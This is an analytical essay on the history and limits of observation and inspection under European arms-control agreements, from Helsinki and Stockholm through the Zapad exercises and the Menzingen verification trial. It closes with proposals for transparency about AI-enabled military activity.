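The Helsinki Final Act let hosts invite whomever they liked, and the two alliances used that freedom differently. In the first six months, NATO members gave notice of seven exercises and invited other countries to send observers, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of the British Parliament. The Warsaw Pact had announced none when NATO (1975), a confidential assessment, was written. The assessment found no evidence that Eastern states were breaking their promises, although it was hard to tell how large their exercises had been. It also noted that Warsaw Pact states had ignored invitations to NATO manoeuvres. Romania had accepted an invitation from Switzerland, which was neutral.

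The Warsaw Pact soon caught up with NATO in giving notice of exercises, but not in inviting observers. By March 1978 it had announced six exercises of more than 25,000 troops, against seven by NATO members and one by a non-aligned state (Hansard, 1978). A British minister told Parliament in July 1984 that the Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979 (Hansard, 1984). Britain's defence ministry had sent only three observers to Warsaw Pact exercises under the Final Act, two in 1978 and one in 1979, according to Hansard's *Warsaw pact manoeuvres observers*.

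The invitations therefore stopped just before the Polish crisis of 1980–81, when they would have been most useful. In the spring of 1981, troops from four Warsaw Pact armies exercised in Poland in Soyuz-81. The Warsaw Pact gave no notice, saying the exercise involved no more than 25,000 troops. That autumn the Soviet Union announced another exercise, Zapad-81, but left out its name and size and gave its location only as an area roughly as big as Poland. About 100,000 troops apparently took part, according to SIPRI.

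In *East–West Confidence-Building*, Darilek (1998) describes the Soviet exercises near Poland as an obvious attempt to intimidate Poles who wanted reform. Observers would probably not have undermined that attempt, because a government trying to frighten a neighbour, unlike one planning a surprise attack, wants its troops to be seen. Darilek thought even the stricter Stockholm rules of 1986 left this problem unsolved, because a state could still call a large exercise at short notice during a crisis.

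### The first compulsory visits

Observation became compulsory on 1 January 1987, and states complied almost at once. Over the next two years they gave notice of 86 military activities and opened 35 of them to observers, according to SIPRI (1989). American officers observed an exercise on Soviet territory for the first time since 1978.

States also carried out five inspections in 1987 and 13 in 1988. NATO members made nine of these 18 inspections, and Warsaw Pact members made the other nine. American inspectors made the first, in an area near Minsk at the end of August 1987, and a British team visited East Germany two weeks later. In October, Soviet inspectors went to an exercise near Istanbul and another in West Germany. East German officers inspected a West German exercise near Göttingen in November.

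The American government reported that it and the British were satisfied with the first two inspections, despite some disagreement over restricted areas and trouble with the British team's communications in East Germany. SIPRI later obtained eight inspection reports from the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union. All were broadly positive, but several complaints recurred: inspections started late, NATO teams had underpowered radios, and hosts declared places off limits. Inspectors also struggled to get a clear idea of an exercise's scope because they could not reach all the areas or people they wanted.

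Those complaints support the critics who say visitors see too little. But no inspecting state claimed that an exercise differed from its notification, so the visits confirmed that states were following the rules. The hosts do not seem to have complained publicly that inspectors learned too much. That is weak evidence that the hosts lost no secrets, since a government that had lost one would have had good reason to keep quiet.

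The only formal complaint SIPRI found for 1988 concerned a NATO exercise. In 1986 the United States had forecast that its exercise Certain Challenge, planned for West Germany in September 1988, would involve 60,000 to 75,000 troops. The figure rose to about 97,000 in the calendar for 1988, and 128,500 took part. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia complained that West Germany had not issued its own forecast two years ahead. West Germany and the United States replied that only the Americans had to issue one, because no other country's contingent would exceed 40,000.

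In 1988, an exercise a third larger than its host had announced led to an argument about paperwork. The same discrepancy could have caused alarm in 1983. Observers may have helped, but the two alliances were also on much better terms by 1988.

Hosts became more relaxed with practice. In March 1988 observers in Czechoslovakia could use their own cameras and dictaphones for most of their programme, although the rules guaranteed them only binoculars. The next month Finland invited observers from every participating state to an exercise of 13,000 troops, 4,000 below the level at which invitations were then required.

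In Hansard (1989), a British minister reported that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Stockholm Document. In Hansard (1990), another called its implementation generally a success and was pleased that inspection had become routine. Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002) wrote in *Success or Failure?* that people "generally and rightly" regard Europe's experience with these measures as a success story. This is hard to dispute as a judgement on whether states kept their promises in the late 1980s.

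### How observation became rare

The number of notifiable exercises fell by almost 80 per cent between 1987 and 1990. The table uses SIPRI's later, slightly revised figures.

| Years | NATO | Warsaw Pact and its former members | Neutral and non-aligned | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 21 | 25 | 2 | 48 | 48 |
| 1988 | 14 | 22 | 3 | 39 | 39 |
| 1989 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
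| 1990 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 1996–2000 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 2001–2003 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.7 |

These exercises required notice, and even fewer required observers. The number fell even though states lowered the thresholds in 1992, which should have brought more exercises under the rules.

Much of the decline was good news. Armies were shrinking, governments felt less threatened, and the former Warsaw Pact countries could no longer afford large manoeuvres. In 1990 states reduced or cancelled 17 of the 21 major activities in their calendars. But SIPRI points out that armies were also replacing field manoeuvres with computer-assisted staff exercises and practising with small rapid-reaction forces, which fell below the thresholds.

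Former Warsaw Pact members account for only three entries after 1990. The 1999 and 2000 entries appear to be for Russia's war in Chechnya, which Russia notified as an "anti-terrorist" operation, and the 2003 entry is for an exercise in Belarus. Russia's neighbours therefore could not learn about its training through compulsory visits.

Voluntary visits did not fill the gap. By 2002, 15 of the 47 participating states with armed forces had never invited the others to a military facility, a formation or a smaller exercise. Inspections could also be rare. According to Hansard (1997), Britain received one inspection and seven evaluation visits between early 1992 and March 1997. In the inspection, Russian officers watched a Royal Marines brigade exercise in Scotland.

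Some governments saw the problem early. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering the notification threshold to 5,000 troops, and in 1998 Ukraine proposed lowering the observation threshold from 13,000 to 9,000 troops. Neither proposal won consensus. NATO had argued earlier in the decade that lower thresholds would interfere with everyday training.

Large Western exercises returned in the 2010s. NATO's Trident Juncture in 2018 involved about 50,000 troops. Norway invited observers from all OSCE states, and Russia and Belarus sent officers. Russia observed a major NATO exercise under the compulsory rules without having opened one of its own.

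### The Zapad exercises

Russia's best-known exercises on its western side are called Zapad, Russian for "west". Russia has held them every four years since 2009, with Belarus taking part. Their declared size has been in dispute since before 2009.

| Exercise | Declared size | Other figures | Access for observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad-81 | None given | About 100,000 | No NATO observers |
| Zapad-99 | Below the notification thresholds | Up to 50,000 | No duty to invite |
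| Zapad-2009 | About 12,500 | Higher if combined with a parallel exercise, Ladoga-2009 | No duty to invite |
| Zapad-2013 | Under 13,000 | About 70,000 or more | No duty to invite |
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | From "over 40,000" to 70,000 | Belarus invited seven nearby states |
| Zapad-2021 | 12,800 in Belarus | 200,000 overall, according to Russia | No duty to invite |
| Zapad-2025 | About 13,000 in Belarus, later halved | From 30,000 to 100,000 overall | Belarus invited all OSCE states |

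Zapad-99 simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and on Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Troops from five military districts reportedly took part. Germany formally asked Russia for clarification, and Russia answered that the exercise had not reached the thresholds. Switzerland asked Russia a similar question in February 2004 and got a similar answer.

In 2009, 2017 and 2021, the declared figures for the exercise, or for its Belarusian part, were all within 500 troops of the observation threshold. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Either military planners sized the exercises to fit the threshold, which the rules allow, or officials adjusted the announced figures. If states had accepted Ukraine's 1998 proposal, Russia and Belarus would have had to admit observers to these exercises or announce far fewer troops.

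Some of the large gaps between the figures exist partly because the figures count different things. Russia's total of 200,000 for 2021 covered training grounds in both Russia and Belarus and included forces that the Vienna Document does not count. Observers at one training ground in Belarus could not have checked that total.

In 2017 Belarus invited observers from Ukraine, Poland, the three Baltic states, Sweden and Norway to the Zapad exercise. According to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025), Belarus was then trying to improve its relations with the West and had refused to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea. Even so, after the exercise the head of Ukraine's armed forces, Viktor Muzhenko, said that Russia had left troops behind in Belarus. Russia denied this, and the observers could not settle the dispute because they had already gone home.

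Russia declared fewer than 13,000 troops for each of Zapad-2013, Zapad-2017 and Zapad-2021. It seized Crimea about five months after Zapad-2013 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about five months after Zapad-2021. No attack followed Zapad-2017, although Western officials were convinced that Russia had misstated the exercise's size. The declared size was therefore a poor guide to what Russia would do next.

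### The requests of 2021 and 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again from that autumn. In April and December, many states tried to use the Vienna Document's procedure for explaining unusual military activity, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia ignored a Ukrainian request that year and insisted it was "not obliged" to explain, the Armenian news site Mamul.am reported.

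Early in 2022 Russia announced that it would no longer accept inspections and evaluation visits because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Latvia's defence minister, Artis Pabriks, called this "a poor excuse", and his ministry said the pandemic had not stopped Russia from holding military exercises. Russian officers had also carried out an inspection in northern Germany during the pandemic, in August 2020, with masks and physical distancing, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

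The German inspection also shows how little contact inspectors may have with the forces they have come to see. DTRA's liaison team made sure the Russians met none of the American troops returning from the exercise Defender Europe 2020. The agency counted this as a success, partly because of the risk of infection. It also said it had held Russia "in-check", which suggests that infection was not its only concern.

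On 10 February 2022 Russia and Belarus began Union Resolve, a joint exercise in Belarus. The reference article *Vienna Document* reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus the same day for its numbers of troops, tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces, the expected number of aircraft sorties, and details of rapid-reaction forces. Russia's defence ministry had already said that the exercise would stay within the Vienna Document's observation thresholds, although Russia had sent nearly 30,000 troops to Belarus.

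Belarus did offer some access. On 14 February Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that his Belarusian counterpart had agreed to let the Ukrainian military attaché attend the exercise. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay. Four days later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

An attaché at a training ground in mid-February would have had little chance of discovering the plan, since many Russian soldiers later said their commanders had told them they were going on exercise. Russia gave larger warning signs outside the training ground when it declined to explain its build-up, closed itself to inspectors, and kept its troops in Belarus after the exercise's announced end date.

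Russia's refusal is the strongest case in the record for Schmidt's view that a breach can itself be an early warning, but it probably changed few minds. The American and British governments were already saying publicly that an invasion was likely, based on satellite images and other intelligence. Several other European governments still doubted it, despite knowing of the refusal. Such a warning may be more useful to states without good intelligence of their own, but Ukraine and the Baltic states already had ample reason to distrust Russia.

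### Zapad-2025

Belarus first announced that about 13,000 troops would exercise on its territory near the border with NATO members. It later moved the exercise further inland and halved the number of troops, which, according to Chatham House, removed its duty to invite observers. A force of about 6,500 was also too small to require notice, unless it used an unusual number of heavy weapons.

Belarus nevertheless followed the procedure for a much larger exercise. It told the other OSCE states in 2024 that Zapad-2025 was coming, according to *Belarus' Defense Ministry* (2025), a report by the state news agency BelTA. On 31 July 2025 it sent them the details and invited them all, including Ukraine, to observe. The main phase began 43 days later, on 12 September, so Belarus met the compulsory 42-day deadline.

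Officers and diplomats from 23 countries came, including three NATO members (the United States, Türkiye and Hungary), along with a representative of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre. Russia's representative complained in Vienna that most other NATO and EU members had ignored the invitation (Bushuev, 2025, *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*). Belarus had said that attachés from nine NATO states would have access.

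It is hard to say what the visitors concluded, because the two American officers declined to speak to reporters, according to The Moscow Times, and observers normally report only to their own governments. Public sources give very different figures for the size of the exercise.

| Who gave the figure | Troops | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, after the reduction | About 6,500 | Belarus |
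| A Lithuanian intelligence official | About 8,000, including 2,000 Russians | Belarus |
| A Lithuanian vice-minister of defence | 30,000 | Belarus and Russia |
| Vladimir Putin | 100,000 | The whole exercise |

Bushuev told the OSCE that NATO was holding exercises nearby with some 60,000 troops, and that they were "almost ten times" larger than the Russian-Belarusian manoeuvres. That would put Zapad-2025 at slightly more than 6,000 troops, close to Belarus's figure and about a sixteenth of the number his president claimed. A government may want to give an arms-control forum a smaller number than it gives its own public.

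Observers in Belarus could have checked the number of troops there, and a careful count would have mattered because the two figures, 6,500 and 8,000, are close. They could have done little to check the larger totals, because only about a quarter of the troops were in Belarus if Lithuania's estimates were right. Arms Control Today reports that, according to the Belarusian chief of staff, the two armies practised planning the use of tactical nuclear weapons and deploying Oreshnik, a new Russian missile. Visitors would have learned nothing about that from an infantry display at a training ground.

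Belarus's invitation was voluntary, so in principle it should have been evidence of the country's intentions. No attack from Belarus followed, which is consistent with the invitation. But the size of the Russian force was already better evidence. Only about 2,000 Russian troops were in the country, a small fraction of the force of early 2022, so an invasion from Belarus was implausible with or without observers. Ukrainian officials repeatedly said that the exercise did not worry them.

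Chatham House attributes the openness mainly to politics. The Belarusian president, Aliaksandr Lukashenka, wanted to ease tensions with the West and genuinely feared escalation. The day before the exercise began, the Associated Press reported a deal in which Belarus would free 52 political prisoners and the United States would lift some sanctions on Belarus's national airline. The American observers may have learned something about the troops, but their presence mostly showed that the two governments were talking again.

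Relations with the European Union had not improved in the same way. The EEAS's *Statement by the HRVP on behalf of the EU* (2025) said that the exercise showed no commitment to peace while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Russian drones were violating the airspace of EU members. The EU expected Russia and Belarus to comply fully with the Vienna Document. Bushuev found this absurd, since Belarus had invited everyone. But the invitation covered only the exercise on Belarusian territory, and Russia had stopped implementing the document three years earlier.

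European governments had reasons to stay away. Attending might have helped Russia and Belarus present themselves as responsible while the war continued, and NATO members could follow the exercise by other means. But they gave up the chance to question the troops and let Russia accuse them of refusing the openness they demanded. The Warsaw Pact had made the same choice when it ignored NATO's first invitations in 1975.

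### Iron Defender and the Polish numbers

Russia also accused Poland of undercounting troops, as Western officials had long accused Russia of doing. Poland held its Iron Defender exercise in September 2025. According to Bushuev, Poland told the OSCE that about 8,000 troops would take part, while its deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, told Polsat News that there were about 30,000. Arms Control Today also puts the number at more than 30,000.

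The difference matters because 8,000 troops is below both thresholds and 30,000 is above both. Poland could hold an exercise of 8,000 without notifying anyone, though it might still announce it voluntarily or as its largest exercise of the year. If 30,000 ground troops were in the field under one operational command, Poland had to invite observers from every OSCE state, including Russia.

Both figures could be correct. The minister may have counted sailors, air crews, soldiers who stayed in barracks and troops in related exercises. A notification need not include any of these. Poland does not seem to have explained the difference publicly, so it is unclear whether this is the reason. Russia and Belarus could defend many of their figures in the same way, and a Western government that accepts this defence for Poland can't reject it for Zapad without considering it.

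Bushuev also complained more broadly that Iron Defender, Germany's Quadriga and the Baltic exercise Namejs should be treated as one exercise because they shared "a single underlying operational concept". Western critics used nearly the same argument about Zapad-2017, but a shared concept is not enough under the single-command rule. An inspection of Iron Defender could have tested the Polish figure, but Russia had given up much of its claim to one by refusing inspections at home.

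### Why the record cannot settle the argument

States have never tested observation under anything like experimental conditions. Measuring its effect would require comparing exercises that differed only in whether observers attended. The closest available comparison is from 1987–88, when states admitted observers to 35 of the 86 activities they notified. None of the 86 led to a war, whether or not observers attended. The unobserved exercises were also smaller, and so less likely to alarm anyone.

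Governments also choose when to be open, at least below the thresholds. Belarus invited its neighbours in 2017 and all OSCE states in 2025, when it wanted better relations with the West. It offered much less in February 2022, when it was helping Russia prepare an invasion. Openness would coincide with peace in these cases even if observers had no effect, because governments that want peace have more reason to invite them.

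The late 1980s raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Observation went well while Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy and withdrawing forces from Eastern Europe. The visits probably helped Western governments believe in these changes, which probably also made the visits easier. A count of successful visits cannot separate the two effects.

Better evidence would come from the observers' own reports, most of which remain unpublished, and from what governments did with them. A document showing that a general staff cancelled an alert after its officers returned from an exercise would be stronger evidence than many statements that a visit had gone well. A false alarm that observers prevented would also leave few traces, so the record may understate the benefits of observation as well as the harm from lost secrets.

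### Who still implements the rules

In late 2026, the Vienna Document still formally covers all 57 OSCE states, but they no longer apply it equally to one another. Fifty states had supplied military information by February 2023, four of them late, according to Arms Control Association figures relayed by Mamul.am. Russia refused to take part and calls its refusal a countermeasure. According to Bushuev, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly say that they will not send Russia invitations under the chapter on military contacts, while Czechia, Poland and Ukraine mark some of their information as not for all participants.

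Belarus applies at least some of the rules, as its handling of Zapad-2025 shows. NATO members still prepare for visits. *USAF hosts DTRA delegates for the Vienna Document* (Talley, 2025) describes a rehearsal in November 2025 at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, where American inspectors posed as foreign evaluators and the local wing practised showing them fighter aircraft, workshops and living quarters. Such visits maintain the skills that inspections require, but without Russia, most of the states that inspect one another do not expect to fight one another.

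Two related treaties have fared worse. Russia withdrew completely from the CFE Treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia followed in December 2021, two months before the invasion of Ukraine. The remaining members can still fly over one another but not over Russia. Russia's neighbours have therefore lost Vienna Document inspections, observation flights and the CFE Treaty's detailed data on Russian forces.

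The two sides can still meet at the OSCE. All 57 states, including Russia, agreed to hold a security conference in Vienna on 17 and 18 June 2026. The OSCE acknowledged beforehand that arms control was "under pressure". Russia could resume inspections without a new treaty or a vote in parliament.

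## Whether a host can protect secrets and still reassure

A host that worries about what observers might learn can refuse to admit them, or it can admit them and hide what matters most. Hiding things makes sense only if the evidence that the exercise is harmless stays visible. Arms-control negotiators have dealt with this problem since the 1980s, mostly by simple means such as locked doors, tarpaulins and limits on cameras, nearly all of which give observers less information.

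### Closed doors under the Vienna Document

Paragraph 56 of the OSCE's Vienna Document 2011 lets a host keep observers out of restricted places, as the Stockholm Document did, and the host decides which places are restricted. A host could reasonably close its operations room, where officers may keep plans for a real war as well as for the exercise. But a host preparing an attack would keep its orders in the same room and could give the same reason for closing it, so observers can infer very little from the closure alone.

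The host may also examine and approve the observers' equipment (paragraph 57.3), so it can keep out a device that records radio signals, for example. If it refuses cameras as well, observers have to rely on notes and memory, and their government can't check later whether they misidentified a vehicle. Paragraph 57.7 lets the host guide the observers around the area and give them instructions. Escorts can keep the group away from secret equipment, but the observers then can't follow a column that turns off the planned route.

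Inspectors have a firmer guarantee of access. Under paragraph 81, the receiving state may keep them out of sensitive points and military vehicles, but its restricted areas must be as few and as small as possible. The state may not restrict an area where a notifiable exercise could take place, except for individual installations, such as a bunker on a training ground. Observers have no such guarantee and depend on the list of things that paragraph 57 obliges the host to show them.

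### Counting covered tanks

The CFE Treaty of 1990 needed more exact rules because its inspectors had to count tanks, guns and aircraft. Its *Protocol on Inspection*, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, let inspectors look at weapons only as closely as they needed to count them and identify their types. The inspected state could cover individual sensitive items and refuse access to any equipment, building or place it declared a "sensitive point".

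In return, the escorts had to declare whether each sensitive point, covered object or closed container held any weapons subject to the treaty and, if so, how many and of what type. They then had to "take steps to satisfy" the inspectors that it held no more than they had declared. Covers over the gun sights of ten tanks, for example, hide nothing the inspectors need to see, because the inspectors can still count the tanks and recognise the model.

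Closed rooms were a harder problem, and the negotiators knowingly left a gap in the rules for them, as the American reading in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* shows. Escorts could refuse entry to a room if its doors were no more than two metres wide, because even the smallest towed gun limited by the treaty was wider than that when assembled. Some small mortars could still fit through, but the negotiators accepted this so that inspectors could not disrupt a site by searching every room on the pretext of looking for mortars.

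The Americans also read the host's rights narrowly. Escorts could cover individual items, including large numbers of identical munitions, but were supposed to avoid covering large areas where possible. To ban an inspector's binoculars, an escort had to show that they could do something ordinary binoculars could not. Without such limits, a host could use its protective rights to block most of an inspection.

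The two-metre rule works because tanks are too large to fit through an ordinary door. Observers at an exercise are looking for signs of an attack plan, which may be a few sheets of paper in a room with such a door. The host can declare that the papers concern only the exercise, and can even show the exercise orders, but it can't prove there are no other orders without opening every drawer.

### Limits on cameras

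The Open Skies Treaty protected secrets by limiting the visitors' sensors. The text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) allowed a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate. In a picture with 30-centimetre resolution, an observer can tell a tank from a lorry but cannot see the small fittings on the turret.

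The aircraft could use only sensors that every member could buy, and covers kept the sensors from working on the way to and from the observation flight. Members could photograph a headquarters, but they agreed not to carry equipment for recording radio signals.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, the host could propose a different route because of weather or flight safety but could not refuse access to any area, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The visitors had to give 72 hours' notice, which left the host time to suspend a sensitive exercise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) reports accusations that Russia nonetheless refused flights over Chechnya and within ten kilometres of its border with Georgia.

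BITS (2019), a Berlin research centre, notes that the visiting state and the host both received copies of the pictures, and that other members could buy them. The host therefore knew what the visitors had recorded, and neither side could easily misrepresent it. Observers at an exercise could also give the host copies of their photographs. This would be easy, though it would show the host what had interested them.

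A host can also create something like a resolution limit on the ground by keeping observers at a distance. From a hill 500 metres away, observers could see a battalion cross a river but could not read the screens in its command vehicle. They also could not hear orders or question the crews, so they would learn less than if they were allowed close and the screens were covered.

### Managed access

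The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a member request a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state, including a military base or private factory. Because this right is so broad, members also agreed on "managed access", in which the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over what they will see. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them.

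The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has protected has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The Vienna Document does not require this when a host closes a room to observers, but a host could voluntarily offer them an hour with the brigade's supply officer in place of access to the operations room. Supply records showing that the brigade had drawn enough ammunition for a month of fighting would not fit a ten-day exercise. A host planning an attack could falsify the records, but they would have to match the lorries and ammunition the observers could see.

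No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Members have practised the procedure in mock inspections but have not used it in the kind of dispute it was designed for.

### Preparing for visitors

Hosts need to decide what to hide before the visitors arrive. The US Department of Defense set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program in 1990 to help defence sites do this. The On-Site Inspection Agency, later part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, led the programme, and other members included the Department of Energy, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Commerce. These agencies and departments assessed sites that might be inspected and developed training for site staff.

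At a brigade headquarters, such an assessment might begin with a list of what the visitors are entitled to see. A security officer would then walk their route and note anything else in view, such as a wall map of real war plans or a crate with a supplier's name on it. The staff could take down the map and turn the crate around. Without this preparation, a nervous commander might close the whole building, so a careful assessment can give visitors more access. But visitors also make fewer chance discoveries, and staff who have rehearsed their answers are less likely to say something revealing.

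A host's preparations can look suspicious. In the *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), Podvig describes how the United States and Russia prepared for inspections under New START, their 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. As soon as either country received notice of a visit, it began preparing every site the inspectors might choose. Russia is known to have driven mobile missiles out of a base at that stage. The treaty allowed this, but the move affected how the Americans judged Russia's commitment to arms control. An exercise host usually has at least six weeks before observers arrive, so it can prepare much more thoroughly.

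### The Menzingen experiment

Podvig works at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which tested several of these methods together on 8 March 2023. With the Swiss army and other partners, it held a trial inspection at a disused air-defence missile station near Menzingen, Switzerland. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts, and six watched.

The organisers imagined a treaty under which states had moved their shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the bases of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. They adapted their rules from the CFE Treaty and New START. The inspectors had to confirm that no nuclear weapons remained at the site. Neither side would have to reveal how many weapons it had or how they worked, because the weapons would be somewhere else.

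The hosts gave the inspectors a diagram that separated storage bunkers, which they could ask to enter, from "auxiliary buildings" that supposedly could not hold nuclear weapons. The inspectors spent over an hour walking around the site and found several structures that were missing from the diagram. The hosts said one of these was a launch-control bunker and refused to open it. The inspectors photographed its door with an instant camera and concluded that the bunker was identical to the bunkers marked for storage. By refusing to open it, the hosts protected whatever was inside, but the inspectors could not rule out a nuclear weapon.

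The inspectors could then choose two storage bunkers to enter. The rules gave the hosts time to cover sensitive objects, but let the inspectors watch the entrance so that nobody could remove anything. The script fixed the choice of bunkers in advance. In a real inspection, if a host had hidden weapons in one of the site's 32 bunkers and the inspectors chose two at random, they would have about a 6 per cent chance of opening the right one. If the weapons were spread over eight bunkers, the chance of opening at least one of them would be about 44 per cent.

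One bunker contained a wooden model of an underground weapons vault in its raised position, covered by a tarpaulin. The hosts pushed in the tarpaulin from both sides to show that there was no room for a warhead, which the inspectors could accept without seeing the vault. In the other bunker, an inspector partly lifted a container and judged it to weigh less than 100 kilograms, and a host tapped it to show that it sounded empty. Podvig calls visual inspection "surprisingly effective".

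The radiation measurements went less well. The inspectors first measured the natural background, $B$, and agreed to report an anomaly if the count near a container exceeded

$$B + 4\sqrt{B}$$

The background was 13 neutrons in 150 seconds, which set the limit at 28 after rounding up. An empty container gave a count of 45. The inspectors reported an anomaly and concluded that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons.

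It was almost certainly a false alarm. The organisers had put a radioactive source in the neighbouring bunker to test the detectors, and neutrons from it had probably leaked through. After they removed the source, the count fell to 1.5. The inspectors could have avoided the error by measuring the background inside the bunker without the container, but they could not move it. A restriction on handling objects can therefore harm an innocent host as well as the inspectors.

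Podvig concludes that inspectors should be able to enter any building inside the perimeter, while the host covers the sensitive equipment inside. For a search like this one, that works better than closing rooms. It would have settled the dispute over the launch-control bunker, because the inspectors could have checked whether anything under the covers was large enough to be a weapon while the hosts kept the control equipment out of sight.

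The trial also showed how much outsiders can now see without the host's consent. The researchers bought commercial radar images with a ground resolution of about one metre, finer than the three metres allowed under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty. One image showed what may have been a vehicle moving at the site the evening before the inspection. Limits on visitors' cameras therefore protect less than they did when states signed the treaty. But satellites remain unreliable at short notice. The researchers approached six companies, only two of which could supply suitable images in time, and cloud hid the site on several days.

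The Menzingen trial is a better guide to base visits than to exercises. Its inspectors had to answer a yes-or-no question about stationary objects of roughly known size. Exercise observers have to judge what thousands of moving troops are practising, and no measurement can settle that. The two sides in the trial were also not rivals, and the site had few real secrets left. The trial showed that inspectors can confirm some things with the covers on, but it did not measure how much they learned that a real host would have wanted to hide.

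Podvig writes that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that the most reliable sign of one has been a state's unwillingness to co-operate. This general point also applies to exercises. A host that keeps observers out of many places for good reasons will therefore look more like it has something to hide, even if it has broken no rule.

### What a host cannot cover

A host can usually keep an object, a room or a document secret because observers can do most of their work without seeing it. It is much harder to hide how its troops behave, because that is what the observers have come to watch.

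| What the host wants to hide | What it can do | What the observers lose |
|---|---|---|
| A new gun sight or radio jammer | Cover it or leave it at base | Little, since they can still count the vehicles |
| War plans and orders | Lock the room or clear the desks | Possible evidence of an attack, which supply records can partly replace |
| Radio frequencies and codes | Ban recording equipment and use training settings | Little |
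| How units move and support one another | Keep observers at a distance or cut the visit short | Much of the evidence of what the troops are practising |
| How quickly commanders decide | Script the decisions in advance | A realistic exercise to observe |
| Tired or badly trained troops | Show other units | A fair picture of the whole force |

Suppose a brigade says it is practising the defence of a river line. Observers can get good evidence of whether that is true by watching what its commander does when the imagined enemy gets across. But they will also see how quickly he reacts, and the host can't hide that without hiding the evidence too.

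A host can still protect its secrets better during a visit without making the visit useless. The table extends the earlier signalling example to show how far this might go. It keeps the example's values (2 units to host a visit, and a loss of 40 for an attacker if observers recognise its preparations) and adds an invented loss for the secrets that either kind of host gives away.

| Invented units | Everything open | Rooms closed and equipment covered | Most of the field closed as well |
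|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of lost secrets | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that observers recognise an attack | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Innocent host's total cost, against a gain of 5 | 6: refuses | 4: invites | 3: invites |
| Attacker's total cost, against a gain of 12 | 26: refuses | 16: refuses | 9: invites |

An invitation to observers distinguishes an innocent host from an attacker only if the host may close part of the exercise area but not most of it. Even an innocent host refuses to invite observers if it has to open everything, while a host that can close most of the area will invite them even if it is planning an attack.

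The middle arrangement works here because rooms and equipment account for half of what the innocent host would lose. That may be true of an army with modern equipment and well-trained troops. An army whose main secret is that its officers react slowly would gain little from covers and locked doors, and might refuse observers even if it planned no attack.

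## Proposals for opening AI-enabled military activity to other states

Armies now use AI software to steer vehicles, identify targets, plan operations and advise commanders. The Vienna Document has no special rules for such software and doesn't exempt exercises that use it. A state hosting an exercise with 13,000 or more troops must invite observers whether or not AI helps to drive the tanks. But it need not invite them to an exercise with 500 soldiers and several hundred armed drones, because aerial drones don't count towards any observation threshold.

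Researchers disagree about how much more states should show one another. Miotto (2025) proposes in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states share their plans, report accidents and demonstrate new weapons, but would not start with observation. Egel (2021) proposes in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* that foreign observers be allowed to watch training with autonomous weapons. Several other authors would make software testing more open, though most would give outsiders a much smaller role than running the tests.

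### Why Miotto avoids observation

Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but writes in a personal capacity. He looks for measures that governments might accept soon and considers only AI in weapon types that the Vienna Document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft. He thinks Russia's war in Ukraine has made updating the document unlikely, so he wants states to borrow from it voluntarily. States outside the OSCE could do the same.

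He rules out Chapter VI, on observation, saying it "would likely be perceived as particularly sensitive and intrusive". He doesn't go through the chapter's provisions, but the rest of his article suggests three reasons.

One objection is that a state would be showing its rivals where its software fails. Suppose an army trains a target-recognition program mostly on summer pictures, and the program misses vehicles in snow. A rival that learned this could attack in winter. Miotto therefore expects states to refuse to share even "system cards", the documents in which AI developers describe a model's purpose and weaknesses.

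Another problem is that engineers are unsure how to test military AI. Miotto cites work by the researcher Maaike Verbruggen on whether tests can establish that such systems will behave as their designers intended. If tests can't do this, a host state might reveal secrets without reassuring anyone.

His remaining reason comes from research on cyber forces, the military units that attack and defend computer networks. According to Miotto, Jürgen Altmann expects states that distrust one another to exchange information about their cyber doctrines and how their cyber forces are organised, but not to let one another watch cyber exercises. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan find that like-minded states are more willing to discuss giving advance notice of such exercises and allowing observers.

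Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members, including Russia and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security. They agreed to exchange information on policies, name contact points and report vulnerabilities, but not to invite one another to cyber exercises.

### How far the cyber comparison holds

A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw in the target's software, and the target can repair the flaw once it knows about it. An observer who recognised the flaw during an exercise could therefore make the weapon useless, whereas a self-driving tank is still useful after foreign officers have watched it drive.

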